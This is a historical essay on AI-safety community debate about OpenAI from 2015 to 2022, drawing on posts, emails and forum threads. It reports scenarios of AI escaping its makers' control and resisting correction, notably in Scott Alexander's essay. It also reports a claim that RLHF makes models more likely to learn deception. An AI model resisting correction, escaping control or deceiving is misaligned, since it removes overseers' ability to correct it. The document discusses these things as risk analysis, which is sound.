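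Timing is harder to interpret. If many critics speak up soon after the first few, without any new facts, that suggests they had been waiting until they wouldn't be alone. But a scandal gives people new evidence and an occasion to speak at the same time, so the new critics' reasons matter more than their timing. If they cite things that everyone knew years before, their doubts were probably old.

They may also misremember. Kuran warns that after a revolution people find signs everywhere that it was bound to happen, and overestimate what those involved could have known. Someone who turns against a lab in 2024 may sincerely but wrongly remember distrusting it in 2017. Emails, meeting notes and forum comments from the time are much better evidence than memory, and the only good evidence that private persuasion took place.

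Finally, it would help to compare people who depend on the labs or their funders with people who do not. If people stayed silent mainly out of fear, those with secure, independent incomes should have spoken first, like Granovetter's tenured teachers. Finding that they did would be weak evidence by itself, because people who already trust a lab are more likely to take a job there.

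## OpenAI's founding and the Open Philanthropy grant, 2015 to 2019

Emails, blog posts and comment threads from OpenAI's first years survive, so readers can check what people thought of the lab at the time without relying on later recollections.

### The launch

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a $1 billion research nonprofit that would spread the benefits of AI as widely as it safely could. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk nonprofit co-founded by Yudkowsky, welcomed it the same day. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *OpenAI and other news* (2015) that he had been talking with two of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, as their team came together. He was excited to see OpenAI join the field and optimistic that it would produce promising alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, as well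 as capabilities research, which makes them more powerful.

In November 2021, Soares added a note calling that sentence potentially misleading. As far as he could recall, he had felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" in 2015, and had expressed only the optimism. He had also meant to say that OpenAI was mainly a capabilities organisation and that he hoped it would do a good amount of alignment research too, but his wording could suggest that he was hoping for more capabilities research as well.

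This comes close to what Kuran called preference falsification, and Soares reported it himself. But he was describing a feeling from six years earlier, and he did not say why he had left the pessimism out. MIRI hoped to collaborate with OpenAI and was running its winter fundraiser, so he had practical reasons to be gracious. He may also just have been polite to newcomers on their first day.

### "Should AI Be Open?"

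Scott Alexander was much blunter in *Should AI Be Open?*, published on Slate Star Codex on 17 December. It begins with a fable about wealthy idealists in 1920 who fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anybody can make from the parts of a Model T engine, and send instructions to every household. If the builder makes any mistake, the bomb usually explodes on the workbench and destroys the hemisphere, and within a week both hemispheres are gone.

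Alexander was responding to an interview Musk and Altman had given the journalist Steven Levy. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence eventually, and said that everybody would be able to use it. Levy asked whether that would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most humans are good, so many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor. He thought this was safer than a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else.

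Alexander thought OpenAI's founders were worrying about the wrong kind of person. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who knows that a badly designed AI could escape control and will test it for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins if the two are otherwise evenly matched. The hope had been that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and provide enough of an advantage to win anyway. If Dr. Good publishes everything, that advantage disappears, because Dr. Amoral, or anyone else as careless, can download the work and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

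How much this matters depends partly on the speed of "takeoff", the move from AI less capable than humans to AI far more capable. In a slow takeoff, many AIs of similar ability would exist at once, and people could adjust them along the way. The main worry would then be who controls them, and openness would help. Alexander took a fast or "hard" takeoff seriously because evolution seems to have had one. By his reckoning, it took 20 million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, and only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. On an invented scale of evolutionary progress, he gave nematodes 1, cows 90, chimpanzees 99 and modern humans 100. An AI that climbed this scale steadily would go from chimpanzee to human in the last hundredth of the climb. Giving everyone an AI would do little good if the first useful one came only shortly before one that nobody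 could control.

How hard AI is to control also matters. After years of work by excellent engineers, Google Maps still occasionally told people to drive off a cliff, and Google would patch it. An AI more powerful than its makers might resist the patch. Alexander compared this to aliens arriving to tell us that they had created us, that we were supposed to eat our children, and that we should line up to have the fault corrected. Dr. Good therefore needs to test the AI while it is still weak, and publishing it at that stage gives up the chance to do so.

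Alexander concluded that openness makes sense if takeoff is slow and control is easy, but could kill everyone if takeoff is fast and control is hard. If takeoff is fast but control is easy, the danger is a malicious developer, whom Alexander called "Dr. Evil", and this is a reason to keep the research from him. Alexander said much less about a slow takeoff with hard control. In that case, openness would help outsiders find faults in a published system, but nobody could recall the system afterwards.

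He then questioned the founders' fears. If they feared one company dominating an essential technology, Microsoft had done that with Windows, and Apple and Google had still outcompeted it. He argued that the government would break up or regulate a company that became too powerful, unless AI advanced too quickly for the government to respond, as in a fast takeoff. Even Google taking over the world seemed to him much less bad than human extinction. This part of his case is weaker than the rest because it relies on governments noticing a new source of power and acting in time.

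Alexander ended by asking why the founders, who worried about superintelligence and had read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on it, would do this. His biggest hope was that they were smarter than he was and knew something he did not. Failing that, he hoped they had made a simple error, which people like them would soon correct. He feared that competition had become so intense that a Dr. Good was gambling in desperation. If that was their strategy, he said, he would not question the decisions of "people smarter and better informed than I am."

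In all three explanations the founders mean well. Alexander did not consider that they might want the power or the glory for themselves. He still feared that humanity would "blunder our way into extinction", but because he read the founders charitably, he asked very little of OpenAI. He hoped that its leaders would not skimp on safety research and would have some process for deciding which results to hold back, but he did not ask them to show that they had such a process.

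### What the founders wrote to each other

Many of the founders' emails became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI's own releases, and a LessWrong user collected them in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In May 2015, Altman told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Alexander's guess about well-meaning people in a race was fair, though the emails also show a strong wish to beat Google.

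On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might make the world more dangerous. (His name is blacked out in the LessWrong collection but visible in *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), an issue of Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that reprints court documents.) Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, summarised Alexander's argument and replied that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup".

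OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in response to Musk's lawsuit, as proof that he had never thought the mission required OpenAI to open-source its most advanced AI. The quotation in its statement ends just before the remark about recruitment.

Alexander's charitable hope was therefore partly right, since two of the founders had accepted his essay's main point within 16 days of its publication. A cynic who thought the talk of openness was meant to attract staff would also have been partly right. The founders were partly open about their reservations. In March 2016, Brockman drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact-checker saying that in the longer term it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Even so, outsiders were still arguing in 2017 about a commitment to openness that the founders had privately treated as temporary since the month after the launch.

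### The $30 million grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, to be paid at $10 million a year. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) gives the terms. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee the lab's safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy took no equity.

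Open Philanthropy was mainly paying for influence. It thought general support for OpenAI would probably do good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership. It wanted to be close to one of the few industrial groups trying to build transformative AI (AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution) with the researchers to do it. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. From inside such a group, it could help safety researchers work effectively and make their subject more respectable elsewhere. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. By comparison, it recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI that October,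 according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

Someone could accept this reasoning and still think that Musk and Altman should never have founded OpenAI, because a seat on a lab's board may be worth having if the lab is going to be influential anyway. Support for the grant is therefore poor evidence of support for OpenAI's original plan.

Open Philanthropy wrote that it had disagreed with how OpenAI described the risks at its launch, and it listed Alexander's essay among its sources. It thought that distributing AI broadly might reduce the danger or increase it. It noted that OpenAI now expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns, and said it was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements". OpenAI's staff reviewed this text before Open Philanthropy published it.

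The page ends with a disclosure of personal relationships. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates largely on the views of its technical advisers, but did not say which advisers. It had also talked to other labs and to safety organisations, and OpenAI had made the first approach, asking about funding for safety research. Readers could see the conflict of interest but could not tell how much it had affected the decision.

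Open Philanthropy said it would ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, and whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing risk. In his talk that year, Dewey said he had high hopes for the partnership but that it was too early to know what results to expect. The partnership's effect proved hard to determine. A commenter in the later EA Forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* thought it was generally hard to establish what difference any one board member makes.

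### Hoffman's case against OpenAI

Hoffman published *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* the month after the grant. He reported that he could find nobody who would defend OpenAI's conception as their own view, and argued that the lab did harm whether or not its research was leading towards superintelligence.

If it was, OpenAI made an arms race with DeepMind more likely. Hoffman assumed that making AI safe is harder than making it powerful, and that in a fast takeoff there is only one chance to get it right. A lab with a comfortable lead can stop to check its work. A lab with a close rival may skip some checks because it trusts itself more than the rival, and the rival, seeing this, has the same reason to hurry. DeepMind used to have a comfortable lead, but OpenAI was now a credible competitor, and its published results would help create more.

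Hoffman thought it more likely that neither lab was working on anything close to superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI would divert money and attention from groups such as MIRI that worked directly on the long-run problem, and would take up some of Karnofsky's time. Newcomers who wanted to work on AI safety would find a capabilities lab dominating the field's public image.

Like Alexander, Hoffman assumed good intentions. He wrote that people trying to do good had founded OpenAI, that many of its staff seemed genuinely concerned about safety, and that Christiano was one of the most careful thinkers he knew. He was puzzled that good people had spent money on a problem and made it worse. Both men were charitable about motives and still criticised OpenAI in public, which counts against the simplest version of the theory that charitable norms produced the silence.

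The best replies came in the comments on Hoffman's blog. Several readers said he was wrong about the race, because Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had large AI groups before OpenAI existed. Andrew Schreiber argued that DeepMind's AlphaGo program had done far more to start an arms race, because it alarmed governments in Asia by beating the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 and then winning 60 games in a row against other professionals. Hoffman admitted that he might have overrated DeepMind, but pointed out that Open Philanthropy seemed to have made the same mistake.

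The founders' emails, which neither side could read in 2017, support Hoffman on the rivalry. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would "get whipped" unless it hired the best people. These messages show that the labs competed fiercely for staff, but not that either neglected safety as a result. In June 2017, a reader of Hoffman's blog linked to safety research the two labs had done together.

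Christiano, speaking only for himself, conceded that OpenAI was not then investing much in alignment. He agreed that an extra lab makes coordination harder, all else being equal, but thought Hoffman had exaggerated the effect. He said the real disagreement was about whether OpenAI would be more committed than others to making AI go well. He asked Hoffman what he would do in Musk's position if he thought Google and DeepMind were likely to act destructively, and whether he would really leave them alone and hope for the best.

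He also advised the critics that, since everyone could agree on a desirable meaning of "open", effective altruists should help OpenAI adopt it instead of making people feel bad about sloppy messaging in the past. This approach uses charitable interpretation to steer an organisation, which can work if the organisation is willing to be steered. Hoffman replied that OpenAI might start by persuading Musk, who, as another reader had noted, was still telling audiences that AI must be democratised. Hoffman had heard two incompatible accounts of OpenAI's plan and was not willing to assume that the one he preferred was true.

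Sarah Constantin, a mathematician and blogger, wrote that Open Philanthropy had made its largest grant ever to the employer of two of Karnofsky's friends and housemates, and that "From the outside, this looks like nepotism." She did not object to finding a candidate through friends, but thought that a funder should then apply some impersonal test. If a grant works by influencing people behind closed doors, the funder can hardly show the public what it achieved. A blogger writing as Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with Dario Amodei, answered that most of the other large AI groups belonged to companies or governments and could not take donations. Hoffman was less troubled by the friendships, since the much smaller grant to MIRI had involved just as many. He objected instead to giving money to whoever already had the most in order to influence them.

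Hoffman (2017) developed this point later in April in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He argued that the $30 million grant was only 3% of the billion dollars pledged to OpenAI, so the lab must have wanted something other than money, namely Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He worried that within a year, prospective donors would see the grant, notice that other safety organisations had not spoken out, and take their silence for consensus.

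The 3% figure was probably too low. In 2015, Musk had told Brockman to announce $1 billion because the $100 million first planned would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI later disclosed that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The $30 million grant was about a fifth of that total, so OpenAI may well have wanted the cash. One of Hoffman's readers suggested this in 2017, pointing out that OpenAI did not necessarily have the money it had been pledged. Hoffman answered that if the grant did make OpenAI significantly larger, his original objection applied, because Open Philanthropy would be enlarging an organisation that increased the risk.

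People in the same discussion suggested several innocent explanations for the grant. Aceso Under Glass offered two, making clear that both were invented. OpenAI might have been willing to give Karnofsky the seat for nothing but charged for it so that it could refuse others, or the money might have been for a safety project that had to stay secret. Hoffman noted that most such stories required somebody to be misleading the public about the deal, so Open Philanthropy's defenders could think well of its motives only by supposing that its published reasons were false or incomplete. He thought it would be hard to uphold common standards of behaviour if people explained every puzzling act with an invented story in which it was sensible and cooperative.

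### What the comments show about fear

On LessWrong, one reader thanked Hoffman for saying what the reader assumed many people "were thinking privately". A comment in the thread described Musk as "too high-status" for people to feel comfortable pointing out his mistakes. When somebody else asked whether safety-minded staff could influence OpenAI from within, the reply was that the prospects were good only if people made it "common knowledge" that nobody credible thought OpenAI's original mandate promoted long-run safety. The concern that private doubts were failing to become common knowledge, which later critics also raised, was therefore already explicit in 2017.

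The thread also mentions the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that ten people could each take an action that would harm everyone, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If they decide independently, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that nobody acts and a 65% chance that at least one person does. With 20 people, the chance that someone acts rises to 88%. The person who acts is the one who misjudged the action most. The LessWrong user Vaniver concluded that if you are considering something that would damage a shared resource and nobody has done it yet, you are probably overestimating the benefits or underestimating the costs.

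This could discourage a first critic, who might take everyone else's silence as a sign that speaking would do harm. But that inference works only if the others have considered speaking and decided against it. If they are all waiting for someone to go first, their silence isn't evidence that criticism is harmful. Other people can also answer a mistaken blog post. No one in the thread uses the curse to argue against criticizing OpenAI. The surrounding comments were about violence against AI researchers, and the anonymous user who reported receiving death threats cited the curse as a warning against such violence. The curse applies at least as well to the founding of OpenAI, since a few wealthy people with an unusually hopeful view of a new lab were enough to start one.

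Fear of alienating machine-learning researchers is easier to find. Some people thought the field saw them as cranks or even as a physical threat, and one commenter called this perception a big part of why humanity was doomed if superintelligence was coming soon. Another welcomed a move away from "public geekiness", such as the word "singularity", and suggested recruiting the actor Jon Hamm. A third worried that researchers would see the $30 million as a ploy by the AI risk people to control OpenAI, and would push back.

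The same fear gave people a sincere reason to support the lab. Jeffrey Ladish argued on Hoffman's blog that researchers would take safety seriously only from people who had made real advances in machine learning, which MIRI could not offer. Open Philanthropy cited legitimacy as one reason for the grant. Its plan for building the field depended on professors and students being willing to listen, and Dewey said in 2017 that finding common ground with AI researchers had been easier than expected. The commenters may therefore have exaggerated the hostility, although the researchers who agreed to talk to a large funder were probably friendlier than most.

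The comments are much weaker evidence that people feared the labs or their funders. The remark about Musk is about discomfort with contradicting a famous man, and those who discussed the silence gave no example of OpenAI or Open Philanthropy punishing a critic. Constantin brought up nepotism under her own name, and Christiano answered Hoffman at length and without threats. But anyone too frightened to criticise OpenAI would probably not have posted in these threads, so the threads cannot show how many such people there were.

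Another reason for not criticising OpenAI was trust in friends who worked there. Aceso Under Glass admitted having "outsourced" any opinion on AI risk to Dario Amodei since before he joined the lab, and knowing things through him that could not go in a public comment. Others thought the lab had already changed. One reader said everyone close to the matter agreed that OpenAI was now open "in name only", thanks to the safety-minded people who had gone to work there. Some people did defend OpenAI after Hoffman posted. Ladish thought it wise to have an AI lab guided by people close to the safety field, and Schreiber called OpenAI a "massive boon". But they were mostly defending the lab as it was in 2017, while Hoffman's report was about the 2015 plan.

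### The turn to investors

By then OpenAI was already moving away from the nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had described in March 2017. OpenAI said in 2024, while Musk was suing it, that its leaders had realised early in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. By its account, they and Musk agreed late that year to create a for-profit company, but could not agree on who would control it. Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and to be chief executive, and he withheld funding during the talks. He left in February 2018.

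Hoffman had told his readers to give institutional incentives more weight than "winks by insiders", but neither he nor Alexander had asked what would happen if OpenAI came to depend on investors. Musk had raised a narrower concern in November 2015, when he objected that paying researchers partly in stock from Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman ran, "muddies the alignment of incentives". In March 2019, with a year of Open Philanthropy's grant still to run, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm.

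## The debate over OpenAI from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, 2020 to 2022

In mid-2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model that could continue almost any text a user gave it, and soon began selling access to it. GPT-3 had much the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but was more than 100 times as large. Its success suggested that simply making such models bigger might lead to very powerful AI, and other companies could see that the method worked. From then until OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, members of the AI safety community argued several times in public about whether the lab was making the world more dangerous.

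### A question and its title

In August 2020, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi asked on LessWrong, "Is OpenAI increasing the existential risks related to AI?" (Existential risks threaten humanity's survival or its long-term prospects.) Friends had been asking him this, usually when discussing GPT-3 and how much OpenAI invested in capabilities research. He knew of a three-year-old post on the subject but had seen no discussion of it on LessWrong since, and he wondered whether this was "a debate we failed to have".

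Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, found the question needlessly aggressive, though he did not downvote it. To him, it read as though Shimi were asking whether everyone at OpenAI was "a moral monster". Shimi replied that he was asking about the consequences of the lab's work, regardless of intent, and did not want to accuse OpenAI of anything. Shah suggested two new titles meant "to build in a presumption of good intentions", unless Shimi wanted to challenge that presumption. Shimi chose the first, "Will OpenAI's work unintentionally increase existential risks related to AI?"

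One commenter disagreed, saying people should be able to ask on LessWrong whether some actor is causing some harm without readers assuming that they think the actor is evil. The commenter added that some people are evil, and that asking such questions is how one finds out. Shah answered that perhaps people should be able to ask this way, but that in practice they could not, and wrote, "Is this the battle you choose to fight?" Shah's argument was about how readers would react, and it left open whether the original question was fair.

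Another objection was that the new title excluded a realistic possibility, harm that is neither malicious nor unintentional. For example, someone at OpenAI might expect the wrong people to get control of AI-guided killer drones and kill a tenth of humanity. That person might rush to build advanced AI first, knowingly accepting a slightly higher risk of extinction. Shah thought it very unlikely that OpenAI's leaders believed they were increasing existential risk overall. Shimi said he would call the harm intentional only if people acted while believing they were making things worse on balance.

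The original title covered harm that OpenAI caused by accident, harm it accepted in exchange for something else, and harm it did not care about. The new one clearly covered only the first. A lab that needs money and wants to beat its rivals is under most pressure to accept harm in exchange for something else, so the presumption of good intentions excluded a possibility that needed checking. This did little damage here, because the people who answered Shimi did not limit their answers to accidents. But he still had to put the disclaimer in the title, even though he had already said that he was accusing nobody.

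### Why the question was hard to discuss

Vaniver, who had once worked at MIRI and knew people at OpenAI, pointed out that "increasing" needs a baseline. The baseline could be a world in which OpenAI's employees vanish, one in which the lab collapses and they find other jobs, or one in which they stay and pursue a different mission, and each might give a different answer. Shimi chose the second, a world without OpenAI in which its researchers still exist.

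Vaniver then listed three obstacles to discussing the matter in public, as Hoffman had tried to do. The first was appeals to consequences, the subject of Taylor's dialogue about the puppy charity. People use public discussion both to work out what is true and to coordinate what they do, and the two are difficult to separate. Someone who believes that OpenAI makes humanity less safe may choose the words most likely to persuade the lab, even if other words would settle the question faster. The people with the most information are also closest to OpenAI, so they are likely to be the most careful about what they say. Vaniver noted that it might be very easy to name three OpenAI researchers who reduce the risk, but very difficult to name three who increase it, because of the social consequences and the possible danger to the people named. If so, readers will tend to find praise more convincing,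 because it can be specific while criticism has to stay vague.

The second obstacle was that prediction is hard. If OpenAI's founders were reacting to DeepMind, and OpenAI goes on to build beneficial AI where DeepMind would have failed, then DeepMind's existence will have reduced the danger even though its own work increased it. The third was that an organisation does many things, some good and some bad, so it makes more sense to judge them separately. For example, Vaniver thought that giving everyone access to AI would make things worse, but OpenAI seemed to have already replaced that goal with spreading the benefits.

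Only the first of these obstacles is specific to public discussion. The other two make the question equally hard in private, and they count against confident praise as much as confident criticism. Heterogeneity is a reason to criticise more precisely.

Despite these uncertainties, Vaniver advised people who took safety seriously to consider working at OpenAI, especially on its safety teams. Vaniver reasoned that the lab mattered mainly through its effect on the people it hired. Many machine-learning researchers care mostly about technical problems and pick up their views on AI's wider effects from the people they have lunch with, so it matters who those people are. A researcher with no strong views about when to release a model might also happily accept a management decision to delay.

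Ben Pace, who helped to run LessWrong, gave a mixed verdict. He thought people should have "exceedingly high standards" for any project trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. OpenAI seemed to him to be trying to build AGI as fast as possible, by a different route from DeepMind's, which could leave less time to prepare. He expected to disagree substantially with its decision makers about alignment, and thought this was reason enough to feel gloomy about humanity's prospects. But he was impressed by its caution in releasing models and its decision to cap investors' profits, both of which he saw as against its short-term interest. He was also grateful for the money and engineers it gave Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, a researcher who studied what happens inside neural networks. He said his opinion was not robust and could easily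 change.

Other answers defended the lab. One compared the models that OpenAI could already build to uranium lying around, which it was refining in microgram quantities. It argued that if researchers solved all the hard problems without ever trying a large model, the last step to superhuman AI would only require more money and could come suddenly. By building large models early, OpenAI let people see what was coming. Another answer argued that a company with capped profits was less likely to misuse powerful AI than an ordinary one. A third said LessWrong had already had a good discussion around the time of OpenAI's launch, because Alexander and Hoffman had deliberately started one. But they had written before OpenAI created its for-profit arm and before anyone had seen GPT-3.

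### Yudkowsky's attack and the case for keeping quiet

In autumn 2021, during an argument on Twitter about the social status of billionaires, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He thought it had damaged a "nascent spirit of cooperation" in AI. He argued that nobody involved in the launch had done anything else as important, so the net impact of their lives was their share of that harm "plus a rounding error".

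Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had now condemned OpenAI more harshly than Hoffman ever did, and people still disagreed about whether to discuss it. In *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* (2021), a LessWrong user asked what had happened to that cooperation, whether anyone could repair it, and whether it was wise to debate such things in public. One participant softened even this attack by assuming that Yudkowsky was at least half joking, while another thought he was simply describing how he saw the situation.

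Anna Salamon had come to favour public discussion. She had previously behaved as if "a benevolent conspiracy" had worked out which conversations would help AI politics and which would do harm, but she now believed in it less. She also thought people needed public forums because no working private one spanned the different organisations and preserved past discussion, as a comment thread does. Her second reason answers the suggestion that critics should just talk among themselves, since private conversations may never bring together what different people know, and they leave no record for those who join later.

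Lincoln Quirk opposed discussing the matter in public forums. He thought the debate would not affect what was happening but could create the conditions for a culture war. His comment's score was −2 at one point, which confused a reader who disagreed with him. The reader thought people could not have a good conversation if voters pushed real opinions out of sight. In another reply, a commenter argued that the debate could have an effect, because many people who cared about alignment read LessWrong and might change their relationship to OpenAI because of what they read there.

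A longer answer argued for restraint, on the grounds that plotting in public would be both ineffective and risky. People on a forum did not know OpenAI's incentives or plans and would propose things it could not use. Many of OpenAI's staff had come out of the rationalist community, and it would hurt them to learn that their friends were plotting against them, especially if they thought those friends were misinformed. They might respond by cutting off contact. After several years of bad publicity, managers probably knew how to tell staff to ignore outsiders who did not understand the work. The employees with the most doubts might leave, and those who remained would be more committed to the lab and less willing to listen. Hearing a bad argument also makes people more resistant to a better one of the same kind.

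The writer proposed one-to-one conversations instead. At the writer's company, people handled sensitive matters by messaging privately until one person clearly owned the problem, and that person then held the necessary conversations. The writer thought OpenAI was sincerely trying to make the world better but had no settled view on whether it had succeeded so far.

These are reasonable predictions about how people react to criticism, and most of them apply especially to careless criticism. The company analogy is weaker. Inside a company, the person responsible for a problem answers to a manager, and colleagues can find out whether the conversations took place. Nobody in the AI safety community had the job of raising its concerns with OpenAI, or of reporting back if the lab refused to act. The critics were ignorant partly because OpenAI had told them so little, and asking questions publicly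 was one way to learn more.

An employee who had been at OpenAI for more than five years also wanted the debate to be public, and agreed most with Salamon. These conversations had made the employee "deeply uncomfortable and anxious countless times", and newer colleagues suffered in the same way. This confirms part of the case for restraint, since the criticism did hurt people who worked there. But the employee thought LessWrong handled bad-faith arguments better than most communities, and had stayed at OpenAI and kept taking part in the discussion.

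Participants in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* also argued about whether Yudkowsky was right. One commenter accused OpenAI of intensifying an arms race in three ways. It had strengthened the expectation that researchers publish everything, which would make secrecy harder later. It had added a second leading AGI lab, which made coordination harder. And it had drawn in competitors and investors by making public the technology behind GPT and the scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power. The commenter conceded that all this would presumably have happened eventually, and that founding OpenAI might not have been bad if a race was inevitable.

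Others thought the race was already out of control, and asked why GPT-3 was a worse escalation than DeepMind's AlphaGo. One defended openness by comparing it to arms control, arguing that the United States and Russia could reduce their nuclear arsenals because each could verify what the other was doing. Similarly, a lab that knows its rivals publish everything can pause, knowing it will be able to catch up. The reply was that the leading labs could share information with each other without giving it to everybody else. But that would require trust, which takes years to build, and nobody in the exchange pointed to any agreement that was building it.

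### "Why aren't you?"

A post on the EA Forum that autumn went further and asked why effective altruists were not "freaking out" about OpenAI. Many of its safety researchers had left, several to found Anthropic, and Altman had said that OpenAI aimed more to make a good event happen than to prevent a bad one. The post said that worried people could stop giving OpenAI money and stop advertising its non-safety jobs on the job board of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation. More drastically, Microsoft employees could press their company to stop funding OpenAI and supplying it with computing power, and other AI organisations could refuse to hire anyone who stayed there in a non-safety role after January 2022.

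Any of these would have hurt the lab, but the author did not call for them: "I'm not advocating any of this. I'm asking why you aren't."

One critic replied that both this post and Yudkowsky's remarks were probably harmful. The critic argued that cooperation with OpenAI was very important, and that a casual comment could damage it as much as a careful one but was much less likely to do any good. The critic wanted people to research comments more thoroughly when they might cause offence, and suggested first asking those who had left OpenAI. The author spent about an hour looking for contact details, found addresses for five former employees, wrote to them all and provided an anonymous form.

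The suggestion was fair, but it might not have worked. A user named irving, who had left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019, explained that people with inside experience and a negative impression felt constrained in what they could say publicly. They often also had a conflict of interest, as he did, having gone to work for a competitor. "Ah okay, so it is about not antagonizing our new overlords," the author answered. Irving's point was narrower than that, but it meant that the higher standard of evidence required critics to consult people who did not feel free to talk.

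Others corrected or qualified the post. The author learned that Jan Leike had joined OpenAI earlier that year and was running an alignment team. One commenter thought OpenAI might be less careful than it should be but still more careful than most of the industry, in which case it would be odd to criticise it more than companies that did almost nothing about safety.

### An employee replies to the critics

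In August 2022, Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, published a LessWrong post that sorted common impressions of the company into accurate ones and misconceptions. Altman and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, reviewed a draft, though Hilton said that the decision to write it and the views were his own.

He confirmed some of what critics suspected. By his rough count, about 100 of OpenAI's researchers worked on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy, and most employees had not joined mainly to reduce existential risk. He denied that the lab was purely for-profit, that it was unaware of the danger of a race, and that its leaders dismissed existential risk. He also denied that most of its alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. Of the seven people on the main alignment team at the time of the split at the end of 2020, four were still at OpenAI and none had gone to Anthropic.

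Speaking for himself, Hilton then said that if he had to choose, he would probably rather OpenAI slowed its capabilities work than sped it up. He believed that its leaders cared about reducing existential risk, that their disagreements with the alignment community were "substantially empirical", and that they would change their minds given clear enough evidence. Hilton, who worked at OpenAI, was interpreting its leaders' motives charitably and applying mistake theory to their disagreements with the community.

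The replies were hostile by LessWrong's standards. Adam Scholl thought that basically nobody held three of the five misconceptions, so Hilton appeared to be engaging with criticism while answering much weaker claims than critics made. For instance, the critics Scholl knew of thought OpenAI was making race dynamics worse, not that it was unaware of them. He also found the count of seven researchers technically true but misleading. Another reader explained that many people had joined OpenAI out of concern for safety but worked in engineering and other roles, and that a substantial number of them had left with Dario Amodei. In effect, Hilton's critics were accusing him of being uncharitable, since he had not answered their arguments in their strongest form.

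A reader later observed that the top comment, which called OpenAI reckless and unwise, had 185 points and an agreement score of 119, which are both high for a reply.

One user rewrote Hilton's post as a defence of the cigarette company Philip Morris, retracted the parody for fear of annoying LessWrong's moderators, then restored it after another reader said it had been helpful. Hilton had to apologise for a comment that somebody read as a threat. He explained that he worried communication between the community and the labs would break down, and that he did not himself intend to withdraw because of critical rhetoric. Both incidents are small, but they show pressure towards politeness from the forum as well as from the lab.

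The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputed the idea that evidence would settle the matter. He thought alignment was hard precisely because many dangerous failures look fine early on and go wrong later. Hilton clarified that by "empirical" he had meant differences in predictions rather than values, and that OpenAI's leaders would respond to arguments as well as experiments. Another reader divided the serious problems into those that will produce experimental evidence before it is too late and those that will not. A promise to act on clear evidence gives no protection against the second kind, if any exist. The reader asked what evidence would change the leaders' minds, which is the right question to ask any mistake theorist.

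Wentworth also accused OpenAI of paying "lip service" to safety. He was thinking of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give more answers like those rated highly. He thought RLHF did nothing about the problems that could kill everyone and made models more likely to learn to deceive. Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI before leaving, objected. He said that many machine-learning researchers thought Wentworth's own research was useless, but that they would be wrong to claim Wentworth was not really working on alignment.

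Wentworth then said he would be proved wrong if somebody on such a project had honestly asked whether it would reduce the chance of extinction, when the answer could have been no and a no would have stopped the work. Christiano said this had happened with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web. He had discussed its risks with the team early on and found the case against it very weak. He believed the project would probably not have gone ahead if the case had been strong. Wentworth accepted that this falsified his position and corrected his comment.

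So people on LessWrong could argue about motives and reach a conclusion if the accusation was specific enough to test. But the test depended on one well-placed witness whose account outsiders could not check. Christiano still feared that OpenAI was "fairly likely to do risky things in other cases" despite good arguments against them.

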